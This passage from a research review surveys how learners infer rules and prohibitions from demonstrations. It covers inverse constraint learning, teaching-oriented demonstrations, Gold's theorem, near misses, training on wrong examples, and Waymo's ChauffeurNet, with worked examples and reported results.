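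This guarantee doesn't require the learner to find the exact rule. Two rules that differ only in places the experts never visit will fit the demonstrations equally well. Kim and colleagues give very demanding conditions under which the exact rule could be recovered. The learner would need as many expert policies as there are combinations of state and action, and no policy could be a blend of the others. A grid of 81 cells with eight moves in each would require 648 expert policies. The rule would also have to reduce every expert's reward. Kim and colleagues argue that in realistic problems it is better to aim for safe and effective behavior than for the exact rule.

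The method assumes that the learner knows the reward for every task, that actions have the same consequences in all of them, and that the true prohibition is among those the learner considers. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) builds on this method to train control barrier functions, which a robot's controller can use to stay out of unsafe states. It also assumes the reward is known.

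### When nobody knows what the experts wanted

Traffic recordings rarely include each driver's destination or how much of a hurry they were in. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, show what a learner can still infer if it knows only that all the drivers obeyed the same rules.

Suppose the learner describes each driver by the average seconds per trip spent above 100 km/h and the average seconds per trip spent close behind another car. One driver's numbers are 10 and 0, and another's are 0 and 6. The learner doesn't know the rules, but it assumes each one sets a limit on some weighted sum of these numbers. Someone who drove like the first driver on half of their trips and like the second on the other half would average 5 and 3. Any such limit that both drivers respect also allows this mixture. The learner can therefore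 treat every blend of the demonstrations as safe without knowing what any driver wanted.

The learner can treat only blends of the demonstrated behaviors as safe. A driver who scores 0 for both speeding and tailgating seems safer than either demonstrated driver, but isn't a blend of them. The learner has no information that speeding and tailgating are bad, and the rule could require a certain amount of one or the other. Lindner and colleagues prove that the blends are the largest set of behaviors guaranteed to be safe. For any behavior outside the set, some rule that fits the demonstrations would forbid it.

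This learner forbids whatever the demonstrations don't show to be safe, a principle called residual prohibition. With only a few demonstrations, it is safe but may not be very useful. Kim and colleagues object that such a learner can only replay combinations of what experts have already done, so it may do very badly at a new task. Lindner and colleagues prove that with enough demonstrations the learner will eventually find the best safe behavior, assuming that the experts were close to optimal for their own goals and that those goals were similar in kind to the ones the learner will have.

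Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning cannot always capture rules in the reward it infers. Lindner and colleagues prove that in some tasks, every reward function that fits the expert also makes some unsafe behavior optimal. Suppose a gardener may cross the flower bed on at most one trip in ten, crosses exactly that often, and saves a minute each time. If the learner represents the rule as a penalty smaller than the value of the minute saved, it will always cross, and if the penalty is larger, it will never cross. Only a penalty equal to that value fits the gardener's behavior, and under that penalty, crossing on every trip is just as good as any other choice.

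*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) infers rewards from the demonstrations instead of assuming they are known or doing without them. Its method sorts the demonstrations into groups and learns separate preferences for each group, along with one set of prohibitions that everybody shares. It can therefore represent a hurried driver and a relaxed one who obey the same speed limit. But it relies on differences between people to separate preferences from rules. If every visitor to the park hates mud, their shared dislike could still look like a prohibition.

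### Routes that nobody took

To infer a rule from a detour, a learner has to know what would have happened on the routes people passed up. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) assumes that the learner knows what quantity the demonstrator is trying to minimize and how each action moves the robot. Its program generates routes for which that quantity is lower than for the demonstrator's route. If the demonstrator took the best permitted route, each of these must break a rule somewhere.

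Chou and colleagues' method supports a stronger inference than Scobee and Sastry's, in which one detour only makes a prohibition more likely. But the more efficient route a demonstrator avoids usually passes through many places, and perhaps only one of them is forbidden. If other demonstrators pass safely through all but one of those places, the learner can be certain that the remaining one is forbidden. The method can combine demonstrations of different tasks to identify part of the forbidden region with certainty.

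*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents a method for robots whose movements are too complicated to describe in advance. The learner uses the expert's recordings to train a model that predicts the result of each action. It then starts from a point on the expert's route, randomly changes the next few actions, and simulates what would follow. If the changed version would earn more reward than the expert's, including future reward, the learner treats it as an example of breaking the rule. No robot has to break the rule to produce these examples.

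The researchers tested this in four simulated mazes by comparing the inferred forbidden region with the real one. The new method's overlap averaged 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. The best rival method scored 0.43, although it also had recordings that could contain real violations. The researchers marked the most suspicious 15% of the map as forbidden for every method, so the score doesn't measure how well a method estimates the size of the forbidden region. In five simulated robot tasks, robots trained with the new method committed 35% to 97% fewer violations than those trained with the same rival.

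In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues gave the learner the form of the rule, leaving only one number to estimate. For a running robot that was not allowed to go below −3 on a position scale, a single demonstration gave an estimate of −2.98. For another robot with the same limit, the estimate was −2.05. One demonstration can therefore be enough to complete a rule whose form is already known, but it isn't always.

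The main method still requires a known reward, and it relies on a proof that applies only if the expert's route is the best one permitted. The proof shows that a better alternative must break the rule in at least one step, but the training raises the average score across all the steps, so it also treats some harmless ones as violations. Zhang and colleagues found that many of the steps in these alternatives did break the rule. The simulated routes also leave the area the expert covered, where the learner's predictions are least reliable. If the model wrongly predicts that a robot can cross ice at full speed, the learner may conclude that the ice is forbidden when the expert was only avoiding a slow route.

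## Demonstrations chosen in order to teach

The people who walked around the flower bed just wanted to reach the café and didn't care what an observer learned. A demonstrator who wants to teach can do the task in a more revealing way. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, give the example of preparing a chicken. A cook making dinner only has to keep the raw meat away from other food, but one teaching a beginner will also make sure the beginner sees the hand-washing, because it suggests that raw chicken is dangerous.

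To test whether people adjust their behavior like this, the researchers had 60 people cross a grid of colored tiles, and analyzed the results of 58. Reaching the yellow tile ended the round and earned 10 points. White tiles were always safe, while orange, purple and cyan could each be either safe or make the player lose 2 points, giving eight possible combinations. After some practice rounds, the researchers told everyone which colors were safe. Both groups played for points, but one group also knew that another person would watch their moves and then cross a different grid, and that they would get that person's points as a bonus.

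| Average behavior | Told to do the task | Told to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to a tile already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |
| Share of visits to colored tiles, after the first one | 82% | 87% |
| Variety of colored tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |

People who were just playing took efficient routes. Those who were teaching walked through several safe colors, stayed on them when they could have used white tiles, and stepped back and forth between two safe colors. The two groups won about the same number of points, because extra steps on safe tiles didn't lose them any. The experiment therefore didn't measure how much people would give up in order to teach when extra steps have consequences, as they do in surgery.

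The researchers then gave both sets of paths to a standard IRL program, which assumed that everyone was just playing. It recovered the tile values more accurately from the teaching paths. A route along white tiles reveals little about the other colors, whereas a route through orange and purple shows that both are safe and makes it more noticeable that the person never steps on cyan.

Ho and colleagues explain this behavior by supposing that a teacher imagines what an observer would conclude from each possible path. The teacher then picks a path with probability proportional to P(reward | path)^α, where P(reward | path) is the observer's degree of belief in the true reward after seeing that path. The larger α is, the more the teacher favors the most informative paths. The same reasoning applies to teaching the concept "even number". Someone choosing examples at random is as likely to draw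 2, 2, 2 as 2, 18, 202, but a helpful teacher would avoid 2, 2, 2 because the learner might think the rule was "the number 2".

In another experiment, people moved to one of three goals. Reaching a goal already shows which one it is, but those who were teaching still tended to choose routes that ruled out the other goals early. For two of the goals, they did so on an average of 1.82 trials out of three, compared with 1.05 for people who were just doing the task. For the third goal, the model predicted no difference, yet the teachers changed direction more often. The researchers suggest that the teachers were trying to make their final approach look more direct, which is a way of teaching that the model doesn't include.

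In a separate paper, Ho, Cushman and colleagues point out that such signals depend on the observer understanding that the demonstrator means to convey something. If the observer understands this, a pause or an exaggerated movement can mark a step as essential. A learner that just copies what it sees may treat the pause as part of the method.

### Finding the fewest examples

If a teacher knows the reward function and how the learner will interpret each example, a computer can work out which demonstrations to give. Researchers call this machine teaching. *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) applied it to IRL. The learner starts with the relevant features and has to infer their weights. It treats every choice the teacher makes as at least as good as the alternatives, so each choice rules out any weights that would make an alternative better.

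Suppose a robot has to learn how much its owner dislikes mud. Each minute of walking subtracts 1 point, and crossing a muddy stretch subtracts m points, where m is between 0 and 20. The owner's true value of m is 7.5. On each trip, the owner can cross the mud or take a dry detour that adds a whole number of minutes, from 1 to 20.

The owner first takes a seven-minute detour around the mud, which shows that m is at least 7. On another trip, the owner crosses the mud rather than take an eight-minute detour, which shows that m is at most 8. No other demonstration could narrow this range, because no detour takes between seven and eight minutes.

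If the robot watches ordinary trips instead, with all 20 detours equally likely, it has to wait until both of these have come up. It takes 10 trips on average to see either one, and 20 more to see the other. The two chosen demonstrations therefore replace about 30 random ones. Most of the random trips add little, since a two-minute detour shows only that m is at least 2. But a robot that could tolerate an error of a few minutes would need far fewer than 30.

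Cakmak and Lopes's program picks demonstrations one at a time, choosing whichever rules out the most remaining weights. In four navigation tasks, it tended to start demonstrations near points where two options were almost equally good, like the seven- and eight-minute detours. To perform similarly, a learner given random demonstrations needed about 16 times as many in two of the tasks and about eight times as many in the other two. A single demonstration wasn't enough in the task with two equally valuable goals, because a robot that saw the teacher go to one goal might conclude that the teacher was avoiding the other.

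In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2018) identified a flaw in the program. The program measures what the learner still doesn't know by the volume of the remaining weights. If the teacher demonstrates two equally good actions from the same place, the learner can infer that they are equal. The remaining weights then form a slice with no volume, just as a line drawn across a square has no area. The program registers nothing left to teach, even though the slice contains many different weights.

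Brown and Niekum instead list the boundaries between rewards that would produce the teacher's behavior and rewards that would not. The mud example has two boundaries, at 7 and 8. The program removes any boundary that the others make redundant, then repeatedly picks the demonstration that establishes the most new ones. This may not give the smallest possible set of demonstrations, but it is much faster than checking every combination.

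They compared the methods on 20 random grids, each with 81 cells and eight features. Each demonstration was one choice in one cell.

| How the program chose demonstrations | Average number of choices | Wrong actions after learning |
|---|---|---|
| By boundaries | 17.2 | 0.7% |
| At random | 17.7 | 10.1% |
| By remaining volume, in the most thorough version | 8.5 | 18.6% |

When the program chose examples by their boundaries, the learner made one-fifteenth as many mistakes with about the same number of examples. The volume method used fewer examples only because it stopped too soon.

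### What the teacher has to know

The owner could pick the right two detours only by already knowing that m was 7.5. Brown and Niekum's program likewise has to start from the best policy. A teacher who knows the exact number could tell it to the robot, if the robot could understand it. Choosing demonstrations is most useful when a teacher can recognize a close call but can't put the standard into words. Some surgeons may be able to do this, but an expert whose knowledge is tacit can also fail to notice that a decision was close.

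The teacher also has to know how the learner reasons. Suppose the robot treats its owner as the noisy expert described earlier, who chooses almost at random when the options are close. The two demonstrations then favor m = 7.5 over m = 9 by only about 1.6 to 1, since an owner with either value could easily have made both choices. An owner who knew this could raise the odds to about 19 to 1 by repeating the pair six times. The first robot would learn nothing from the repetition, because it assumed that its owner never makes mistakes. Brown and Niekum's guarantees also assume demonstrations without errors.

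People often choose poor examples even when they know the task perfectly. Cakmak and Lopes asked 80 people to teach a simulated robot to cross a map. Participants chose only where each demonstration started, and the computer drew the best route from there. Five of the 40 people who had no advice chose an optimal set of demonstrations. The other 40 read a short explanation that a path is more informative when the alternatives are also good, and 17 of them chose an optimal set.

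The advice helped most when dark ground used ten times as much battery as light ground. No one in the group without advice found the best demonstration, and the ones they chose were consistent with an average of 54% of the possible weights. With advice, four in ten people found the best demonstration and the average fell to 30%, while the best demonstration would have left less than 0.1%. Some people assumed that the longest path would teach the most, and others started very close to the goal. The computer drew every route, so these poor choices did not come from a lack of skill at the task itself.

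### Learners that expect to be taught

When someone chooses a demonstration in order to teach, a learner can get more out of it by taking that into account, as in the pedagogical sampling described earlier. Brown and Niekum built an IRL learner on this idea. For each candidate reward, it computes which demonstrations a good teacher would have given, then favors rewards for which the demonstrations it received would have been a good choice.

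In one example, the learner receives a single path along a row of orange, white and black cells. Several reward functions would make that path the best, and a standard learner assigns them equal probability. The new learner infers that orange and black are equally good and both better than white, because a teacher with other preferences would have shown a different path. In a simulated ball-sorting task, the new learner also needed fewer demonstrations than a standard learner. But Brown and Niekum's own program had chosen those demonstrations, so the learner's assumption that it was being taught was correct.

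Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask what happens when this assumption is wrong. In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on pavement but not whether it may walk on grass. If grass is allowed, a person who is just walking somewhere walks on it half the time, while a teacher always does, to show the robot that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both stay on the pavement.

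Suppose the robot first considers the two possibilities equally likely, and then sees the person walk on the pavement. If it assumes the person is just walking, it puts the probability that grass is allowed at 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 1), or one third. If it assumes the person is teaching, it puts the probability at zero. A robot that wrongly assumes it is being taught can therefore become certain of a rule that doesn't exist. The opposite mistake only leaves the robot less sure of a real rule than it could have been.

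Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry is general. Let U(person, robot) be how well the two do together on average. The person is either doing or teaching, and the robot assumes one or the other. Then:

U(teaching, assumes teaching) ≥ U(teaching, assumes doing) ≥ U(doing, assumes doing) ≥ U(doing, assumes teaching)

The first and last inequalities hold because a robot does best when its assumption about the person is correct. The middle one holds because the teacher is trying to help a robot that assumes the person is just doing the task, and so should help it at least as much as someone who isn't trying to. A robot that doesn't know whether the person is teaching or just doing the task therefore risks less by assuming the latter.

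When Milli and Dragan tested this on the data from the colored tiles, the robot that assumed teaching did slightly worse than the other robot even with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. One reason is that people don't all teach the way the model predicts. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of the people told to teach, and the others looked more like people just doing the task.

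This mixture explains only part of the result. In simulations where 30% of the teachers behaved like ordinary players, the accuracy of the robot that assumed it was being taught fell to about 90%, still higher than the other robot's. Real people must also have departed from the model in other ways. The unexpected changes of direction in Ho and colleagues' first experiment may be an example.

The researchers also gave the robot a model that predicted people's moves better, but its inferences didn't improve. Predicting what people will do is a different problem from inferring what they want. If only people who want a certain goal take the northern path, a robot can badly misjudge how often they take it and still infer the goal correctly when it sees someone there. Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach instead of having them make stronger assumptions about their teachers. Cakmak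 and Lopes took a similar approach by giving their participants advice, which changed the teacher without changing the learner.

### Learning one person's habits

Even a well-chosen set of examples can mislead a learner if they all come from one person, because the learner can mistake that person's habits for rules. Sometimes, though, the learner should copy those habits. In *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) adapted a small language model to one person's writing using fewer than ten examples. They briefly fine-tuned the model on the examples, then had it write its own responses to the same prompts. Further training made the person's examples more likely relative to the model's responses, and the model's later responses more likely relative to its earlier ones. Repeating this gave them many comparisons from a handful of examples.

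In their main test with users, 16 people each wrote four emails as examples and then compared emails that different methods had produced for new tasks. Participants chose the adapted model's emails in 68.8% of comparisons and those from ordinary supervised fine-tuning in 55.5%. They chose GPT-4's emails in 51.6% when its prompt included the examples, and in 46.9% when it included instructions that participants had written and revised themselves. These models are several generations old, so the exact gaps may not hold today. But the weak result for written instructions fits the finding by Sumers and colleagues about teachers who can't name what matters, since most people would struggle to describe how their own emails sound.

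A few examples gave most of the gain. In a related test on known authors, three examples improved the results by about 12% over a single example, and seven by about 15%. Sets of more similar examples also tended to work better, with a moderate correlation of 0.42. A learner imitating one person's style needs to pick up the optional features too, which would explain the apparent conflict with the earlier argument for variety.

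The method would be riskier for teaching norms because it treats every response the model writes as worse than the person's example, even if the response is an acceptable alternative. In effect, it discourages harmless differences in wording as well as rude remarks.

The adapted models also behaved differently on tasks unlike those in the examples. Many refused to write computer programs, with replies such as "I have no idea how to write code." One model's score on a programming test fell from 0.31 to 0.13. Shaikh and colleagues describe this as forgetting, though the model may also have been imitating an author whose examples contained no code. They restored the original score by having the general model decide which requests to pass to the adapted version. They did not settle how to choose the best set of examples from a person.

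### Using several demonstrators

Adding demonstrators can separate rules from habits. Suppose an operation has 20 optional details, and each surgeon habitually does each one in one of two ways. If only one surgeon demonstrates, all 20 look like rules. If both ways are equally common and surgeons' habits are unrelated, two surgeons will agree on about ten details by chance, and five will all agree on only one or two.

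But surgeons who trained together share habits. If nine in ten surgeons handle each detail the same way, five of them will agree on about 12 of the 20 details. A designer would learn more by adding a surgeon from a different tradition than a sixth from the same hospital.

Demonstrators who disagree can also confuse a learner. If one driver passes a fallen branch on the left and another on the right, a robot that averages their steering will hit the branch. Disagreement can hide real rules too. If one surgeon in five carelessly skips a safety check, a learner that reasons as in the simple count of hat rules will conclude the check is optional.

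One solution is to give more weight to reliable people. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, do this for language models trained on labels from many annotators, such as whether a comment is a personal attack. They adapted the method from earlier work on robots and other agents that learn from demonstrators of mixed quality. For each annotator, it estimates a reliability β between 0 and 1, using only the labels and who gave them. With K possible labels, it assumes that the probability of an annotator choosing a particular one is

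β × (the model's probability for that label) + (1 − β) ÷ K

When β is close to zero, the annotator is just guessing, and their labels have almost no influence on the model. Training adjusts the model and the reliabilities together.

The researchers tested this on comments from Wikipedia, using the 150 annotators who agreed most with the reference answers and the 150 who agreed least. With one label per comment, their method reached 92.4% accuracy, compared with 84.7% for training that ignored who gave each label. Training on the majority vote was sometimes less accurate than training on all the labels, with 66.6% accuracy against 70.8% on a similar task. When the annotators were all about equally good, the researchers' method made no difference.

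People's habits are consistent, so a harder test is an annotator who makes the same kind of mistake every time. In simulations with the largest model, the method's average advantage fell from 17 points with random errors to 5 with consistent ones. The gap narrowed because ordinary training did better, while the method's accuracy hardly changed, although Ghiasvand and colleagues suggest that consistent errors partly hide an annotator's unreliability. The results also concern choices from a short list of labels, and a surgeon's way of operating is much harder to score.

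Another approach is to select people by their qualifications. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), a study evaluating Russian-language models, chose experts by education, professional experience and familiarity with language models. Panels of these experts then trained the annotators with texts that were clearly good, clearly bad or hard to judge, and wrote short guides to reasoning about the hard ones. Such training can reduce careless disagreement, but it can also give the annotators the same blind spots, which would make their agreement less informative.

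Selecting for skill alone can also go wrong. Cakmak and Lopes's participants had perfect routes available and still chose uninformative ones, so a skilled performer isn't necessarily a good teacher. A measure of skill that compares people's answers with a single right answer also counts every disagreement as an error. Suppose nine doctors call all their patients by their first names, while a tenth uses titles with older patients who prefer them. A method that treats the tenth doctor as unreliable would discard the only one who shows the exception. Ghiasvand and colleagues cite work that keeps such disagreements, including a method that assembles a "jury" of annotators to reflect a chosen social perspective.

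### Choosing from a large collection

Developers of language models often have more demonstrations than they need. In *Large Language Models are Demonstration Pre-Selectors for Themselves* (2025), researchers had models pick a representative subset. Fine-tuning on the subset worked as well as fine-tuning on all the data, and sometimes better, which suggests that many of the examples were redundant. But a subset that represents the usual cases well could leave out a rare exception, and the loss would hardly show up on a test made up mostly of usual cases.

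Developers can also select different examples for each new task, usually by looking for demonstrations with similar task descriptions. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that this search can't use information that appears only in a demonstration's solution, because the new task doesn't have a solution yet.

This could be a serious problem for prohibitions and exceptions, which often come up only partway through a task. Suppose an AI agent has to tidy a shared folder. The most useful demonstration might be one in which an expert, while freeing up disk space, found a colleague's files and asked before deleting them. A search that compares task descriptions could easily miss it and return ten demonstrations of tidying folders in which every file belonged to the expert.

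## Showing a learner what not to do

An expert who tidies a shared folder shows an AI agent something it may do. The expert could also show it someone deleting a colleague's files and mark that example as wrong. Without such negative examples, a learner can't be sure of getting some rules right, however many correct examples it sees.

### What correct examples can't rule out

E. Mark Gold proved the best-known result of this kind in 1967, for a learner trying to work out a language from correct sentences. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, gives a simplified version of the proof. A language here is just a set of sentences. The learner hears them one at a time and guesses the language after each one. It succeeds if it eventually guesses the right language and then never changes its guess, whatever order the sentences come in.

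Rules of behavior can raise the same problem. Suppose a library either limits how many books a reader can borrow or has no limit, and a newcomer tries to find out by watching people leave. A cautious newcomer guesses that the limit is the largest number anyone has borrowed so far. If there is a limit, this guess will be right once someone reaches it, but otherwise the newcomer will keep raising it forever. A bolder newcomer decides that there is no limit after seeing someone leave with ten books. If the limit is twelve, nothing the newcomer sees will correct this mistake.

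Gold's theorem implies that no method of guessing a library's borrowing limit from watching people borrow works for every library. Suppose a method works whenever there is a limit. If we show it only people borrowing one book, it will eventually settle on a limit of one. If we then add people borrowing two, it will eventually settle on two, and so on. A library with no limit could produce exactly this sequence, and the method would never settle.

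Refusals solve the problem because a newcomer who also sees the librarian turn people away can assume there is no limit until the first refusal, then guess that the limit is the largest number the librarian has allowed. Gold found a similar difference for grammars. Learners who also hear incorrect sentences, labeled as such, can learn a very broad class of languages, while correct sentences alone are not enough even for a much simpler class.

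The difficulty comes from candidates that sit inside one another, so that every example of the smaller one also fits the larger. Johnson warns against some common misreadings of the theorem, such as the idea that it shows a single language can be too complicated to learn. The theorem applies to every learner, whatever its biases or memory. The cautious newcomer in effect follows the size principle, which works for every limit and fails only when there is no limit. Having fewer candidates helps more. Someone who already knows that no library lends more than 50 books at a time can learn the limit just by watching.

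Johnson imagines a child who learns all the sentences of English plus some that put the verb first, such as "Kicked Mary the boy." No correct sentence would show the child that the extra ones are wrong. Many researchers think children are rarely told that such sentences are wrong, yet children don't end up speaking such a language. Some conclude that part of the knowledge must be innate. Others suggest that children notice when a form they would expect never turns up, much as an observer can infer a rule from seeing people walk around a flower bed. Gold's learner can't rely on a sentence's absence, because it has to succeed even if that sentence appears very late.

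For some purposes, a learner doesn't need the whole rule. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) compares Gold's result with a later one by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, whose learner only has to produce new correct sentences. It can keep to a safe part of the language without finding out where the language ends. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) reports that, from the same correct examples, a learner can identify the language only in very restricted families but can learn to produce new sentences in any countable family, meaning one whose members could be numbered in a list. *Representative Language Generation* (2025) reports that covering the full breadth of the language is as hard as identifying it, so a learner that has to do this loses the advantage.

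Similarly, a trainee surgeon might learn to operate acceptably from good examples alone and still be unable to judge whether a colleague's unfamiliar technique is acceptable. The theorem guarantees only that the learner will eventually stop making mistakes, not that it will make few.

### Near misses

Some negative examples are much more useful than others. Patrick Winston studied which ones in his MIT thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (1970). He called them near misses. Each differs from a correct example in a single important respect, so the learner knows what went wrong. A later lecture, *Learning* (2010), illustrates this with an arch made of three toy blocks, two standing upright and the third lying across them. If the teacher pushes the uprights together until they touch and says that this is no longer an arch, the learner can infer that an arch needs a gap. If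 the teacher instead puts the third block on the floor, the learner can infer that the uprights have to support it.

A bad example that differs in many ways teaches much less. In the count of hat rules, which had ten features, the father's performance left 1,024 possibilities. One further example would leave this many:

| Further example | Rules left |
|---|---|
| Right, differs in four features | 64 |
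| Wrong, differs in one feature | 512 |
| Wrong, differs in three features | 896 |
| Wrong, differs in all ten features | 1,023 |

So while variety helps with correct examples, a wrong one is most useful when it differs from a correct one in just one way. Suppose only three of the ten features matter. A second correct performance that changes the other seven leaves eight possible rules. Further correct performances can't remove any of these, because they will all share the three features that matter. Three near misses, each changing one of those three features, rule out all but the right rule, for a total of five examples. A learner that always chose the strictest remaining rule would reach the same answer without the near misses, but it would risk mistaking the expert's habits for rules.

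A teacher has to know which features matter to construct a near miss, and an expert whose knowledge is tacit may not know them. Beginners can help, since a student who gets nearly everything right produces near misses without trying. This is another reason to ask surgeons about errors they have seen.

### Learning from wrong answers

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, measured what wrong answers add when a language model learns to answer questions. They used Mistral-7B, a small open model, and a set of grade-school science questions. One question asks whether sodium, chlorine, table salt or salt water is a compound. They trained one copy of the model to reproduce right answers, such as "table salt", and another to reproduce wrong ones, such as "salt water". For a new question, they scored each option by its log probability under the first copy minus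 its log probability under the second.

Subtracting logarithms has the same effect as dividing the probabilities. Suppose the first copy gives "table salt" a probability of 30% and "salt water" 35%, because both sound plausible. By itself, it would wrongly choose salt water. If the second copy gives them 20% and 50%, the ratios are 1.5 and 0.7, so the combined system chooses table salt.

Before this training, the model answered 60% of the test questions correctly. Training on 6,615 right answers raised its accuracy to 66%, and using both copies, with the second trained on the same number of wrong answers, raised it to 81%. On another test, where the model had to choose a sensible way to complete a short text, its accuracy was 83%, 85% and 96% respectively.

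Most of the improvement on the science questions came from the first few hundred wrong answers. Going from 64 to 128 wrong answers added nearly 15 points, while each doubling of the right answers added less than one point on average. The right answers were hardly necessary, since accuracy rose in much the same way when Hamdan and Yuret replaced the first copy with the original model, leaving only wrong answers as new training material.

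A few hundred wrong answers can't contain the facts needed for more than a thousand test questions. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model already had most of the knowledge but gave too much probability to plausible mistakes. Training on right answers made those answers more likely without making the plausible wrong ones much less likely. The second copy distinguished right answers from plausible wrong ones more sharply, and it assigned right answers lower probability even though this training included none.

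Plausible errors helped most, which fits Winston's idea. Wrong options from the same question worked better than wrong answers to other science questions or unrelated text, such as answering the question about compounds with "is playing the piano". But even the unrelated text raised accuracy to about 70%, perhaps because a copy trained on unrelated answers learns to ignore the question. Subtracting its score would then remove the advantage of phrases that are likely in any context. If so, some of the method's benefit has little to do with learning from particular mistakes.

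Hamdan and Yuret tested only multiple-choice questions, because a pair of models can't easily write text together. The format also makes negative examples look more informative than they usually are. Ruling out one of four options leaves only three, but when a model writes its own answer, ruling out one wrong response leaves countless others, many of them also wrong.

### Warnings that a model copies

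A developer might hope to get the same benefit more simply by adding wrong examples, labeled with a warning, to ordinary training data. Enkhbayar (2025) tried this in *Learning from Negative Examples*, using code that contained security holes. Enkhbayar fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, on different kinds of material mixed with clean code, then tested it by asking for programs that could easily have such holes, such as ones that handle logins or query a database.

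| Material added in training | Outputs with insecure code |
|---|---|
| None (the model before training) | 16.7% |
| Insecure code presented as correct | 83.3% |
| Insecure code labeled "do not use" | 76.7% |
| Descriptions of security holes, without code | 33.3% |
| Passing references, as in fiction or news | 23.3% |
| Extra clean code only | 10.0% |

The warning made no statistically significant difference. The model trained on labeled code also wrote the warning in all its outputs, including the 23% that did not contain the insecure code. It seems to have learned that code comes with a warning, but not what the warning was for.

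The model has only about three billion parameters, far fewer than leading models, and the test was probably small too. The paper doesn't state how many outputs each percentage covers, but every figure in the table is a multiple of 1/30. If there were 30 outputs for each kind of material, the label reduced the number of insecure outputs from 25 to 23. A test that small could easily miss a modest benefit. But the increase from 5 to 23 is very unlikely to be due to chance, so training on labeled examples clearly did harm.

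Enkhbayar also examined the internal activity of another small model. A feature associated with running code was about equally active whether the model produced insecure code with or without a warning, and much less active when it produced secure code. Enkhbayar takes this as evidence that the model doesn't separate describing a security hole from creating one. But the insecure code itself might activate the feature, whether or not the model understood the warning.

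These results are compatible with Hamdan and Yuret's, though they seem to contradict them. In both experiments, training a model to reproduce wrong examples made it more likely to produce them. Hamdan and Yuret's second copy would have given bad answers, but they used it only to penalize answers. Supervised fine-tuning makes every word of an example more likely, so adding a warning only gives the model more words to copy. Enkhbayar points out that nothing in the training penalized the insecure code.

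A wrong example therefore helps when training pushes the model away from it and harms when training makes the model copy it. If we count each output in Enkhbayar's figures as either secure or insecure, the original model favored secure code by 5 to 1, and the model trained on insecure code without warnings favored insecure code by 5 to 1. Dividing the first model's probabilities by the second's, as Hamdan and Yuret did, would favor secure code by 25 to 1. Enkhbayar did not try this, and it would be much harder with whole programs than with four short answers.

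Developers can also train the push into a single model. Direct preference optimization, for example, trains the model on pairs of good and bad responses, making the good one in each pair more likely relative to the bad one. The email-writing method described earlier worked similarly, using the model's own drafts as the bad responses.

Putting a wrong example in a prompt avoids the copying that comes from training on it, but it may not help much. In *Failures Are the Stepping Stones to Success*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5, now an old model, one right example and one wrong one, and told it to learn from the first and avoid the mistakes in the second. Compared with giving two right examples similar to the new problem, this made no difference to accuracy on three of seven sets of reasoning problems and lowered it by one to four points on the other four.

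The researchers had more success using wrong answers to choose correct examples. For each new problem, they found a similar one that the model had previously got wrong, then a correctly solved problem that resembled the one it got wrong. A prompt with this example and one other correct example did better than a prompt with two similar correct examples on six of the seven sets. But two correct examples chosen at random did almost as well, with differences of at most about two points.

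### Crashes the experts never had

Engineers working on self-driving cars faced a shortage of negative examples years earlier. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes a system from the self-driving company Waymo that learned from some 30 million examples of expert driving, equal to about 60 days of continuous driving. The system learned to predict where the expert would drive next from a simplified view of the road from above. In simple simulated tests, a version that only copied the experts stopped at stop signs and kept to its lane. But the recordings contained no collisions, and when a car was parked at the side of the street, this version hit it in about half the runs and sometimes got stuck behind it.

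Copying could also teach the system the wrong cue for stopping. The input included the car's recent movements, and an expert close to a stop sign is already slowing down. The system could learn to stop only when it was already slowing, and then it would never begin to slow down. The engineers hid the past movements in half the training examples, so the system had to use other cues, such as the sign.

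To get examples of bad driving, the engineers altered the recordings. They shifted the car by up to half a meter in each direction and turned it by up to 60 degrees partway along its route, then drew a smooth path back to where the expert had gone. Some of these paths hit other vehicles or left the road, and the engineers deliberately kept them. They gave the altered examples a tenth of the weight of real ones so that the system wouldn't learn to drive like that. They also added penalties for predicting a position that overlapped another object or extended off the road.

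| Training | Runs that hit the parked car | Runs that recovered from drifting off course |
|---|---|---|
| Copying experts | About half | None |
| Adding altered examples | About half | At least half |
| Adding penalties as well | About half | At least half |
| Penalties, with copying at half weight | About half | All |
| Penalties, with no copying in a random half of examples | 10% | All |

Altered examples helped the system recover from drifting because each one showed a way back. They did not reduce collisions with the parked car. Adding penalties did not reduce them either while the system still copied every altered path, including those that ended in a crash. Collisions fell only when the engineers switched off copying for a random half of the examples, so that the penalties guided the system in those. Each figure comes from 20 runs, so 10% means two collisions. In some runs, the car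 started too fast for even a perfect driver to get around the obstacle.

The final system handled slow cars worse than the version that copied at half weight. In the two runs where it approached a slow car fastest, it tried to squeeze past and scraped the edge of the road. A system can't learn from a collision penalty what a sensible driver would do instead, and this one had less expert driving to learn that from.

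Bansal and colleagues also compared the systems' predictions with recordings of experts they hadn't trained on. The version that only copied matched the experts more closely than the final system did, even though it was a far worse driver. The test favored it because its predictions never moved the car, so its small errors could not build up.

The engineers wrote a penalty for collisions, so the system did not have to learn from the examples that collisions are bad. The artificial crashes provided cases where the penalty applied. This approach suits a prohibition that an engineer can define in terms of overlapping shapes, but a penalty for frightening cyclists would be much harder to write.

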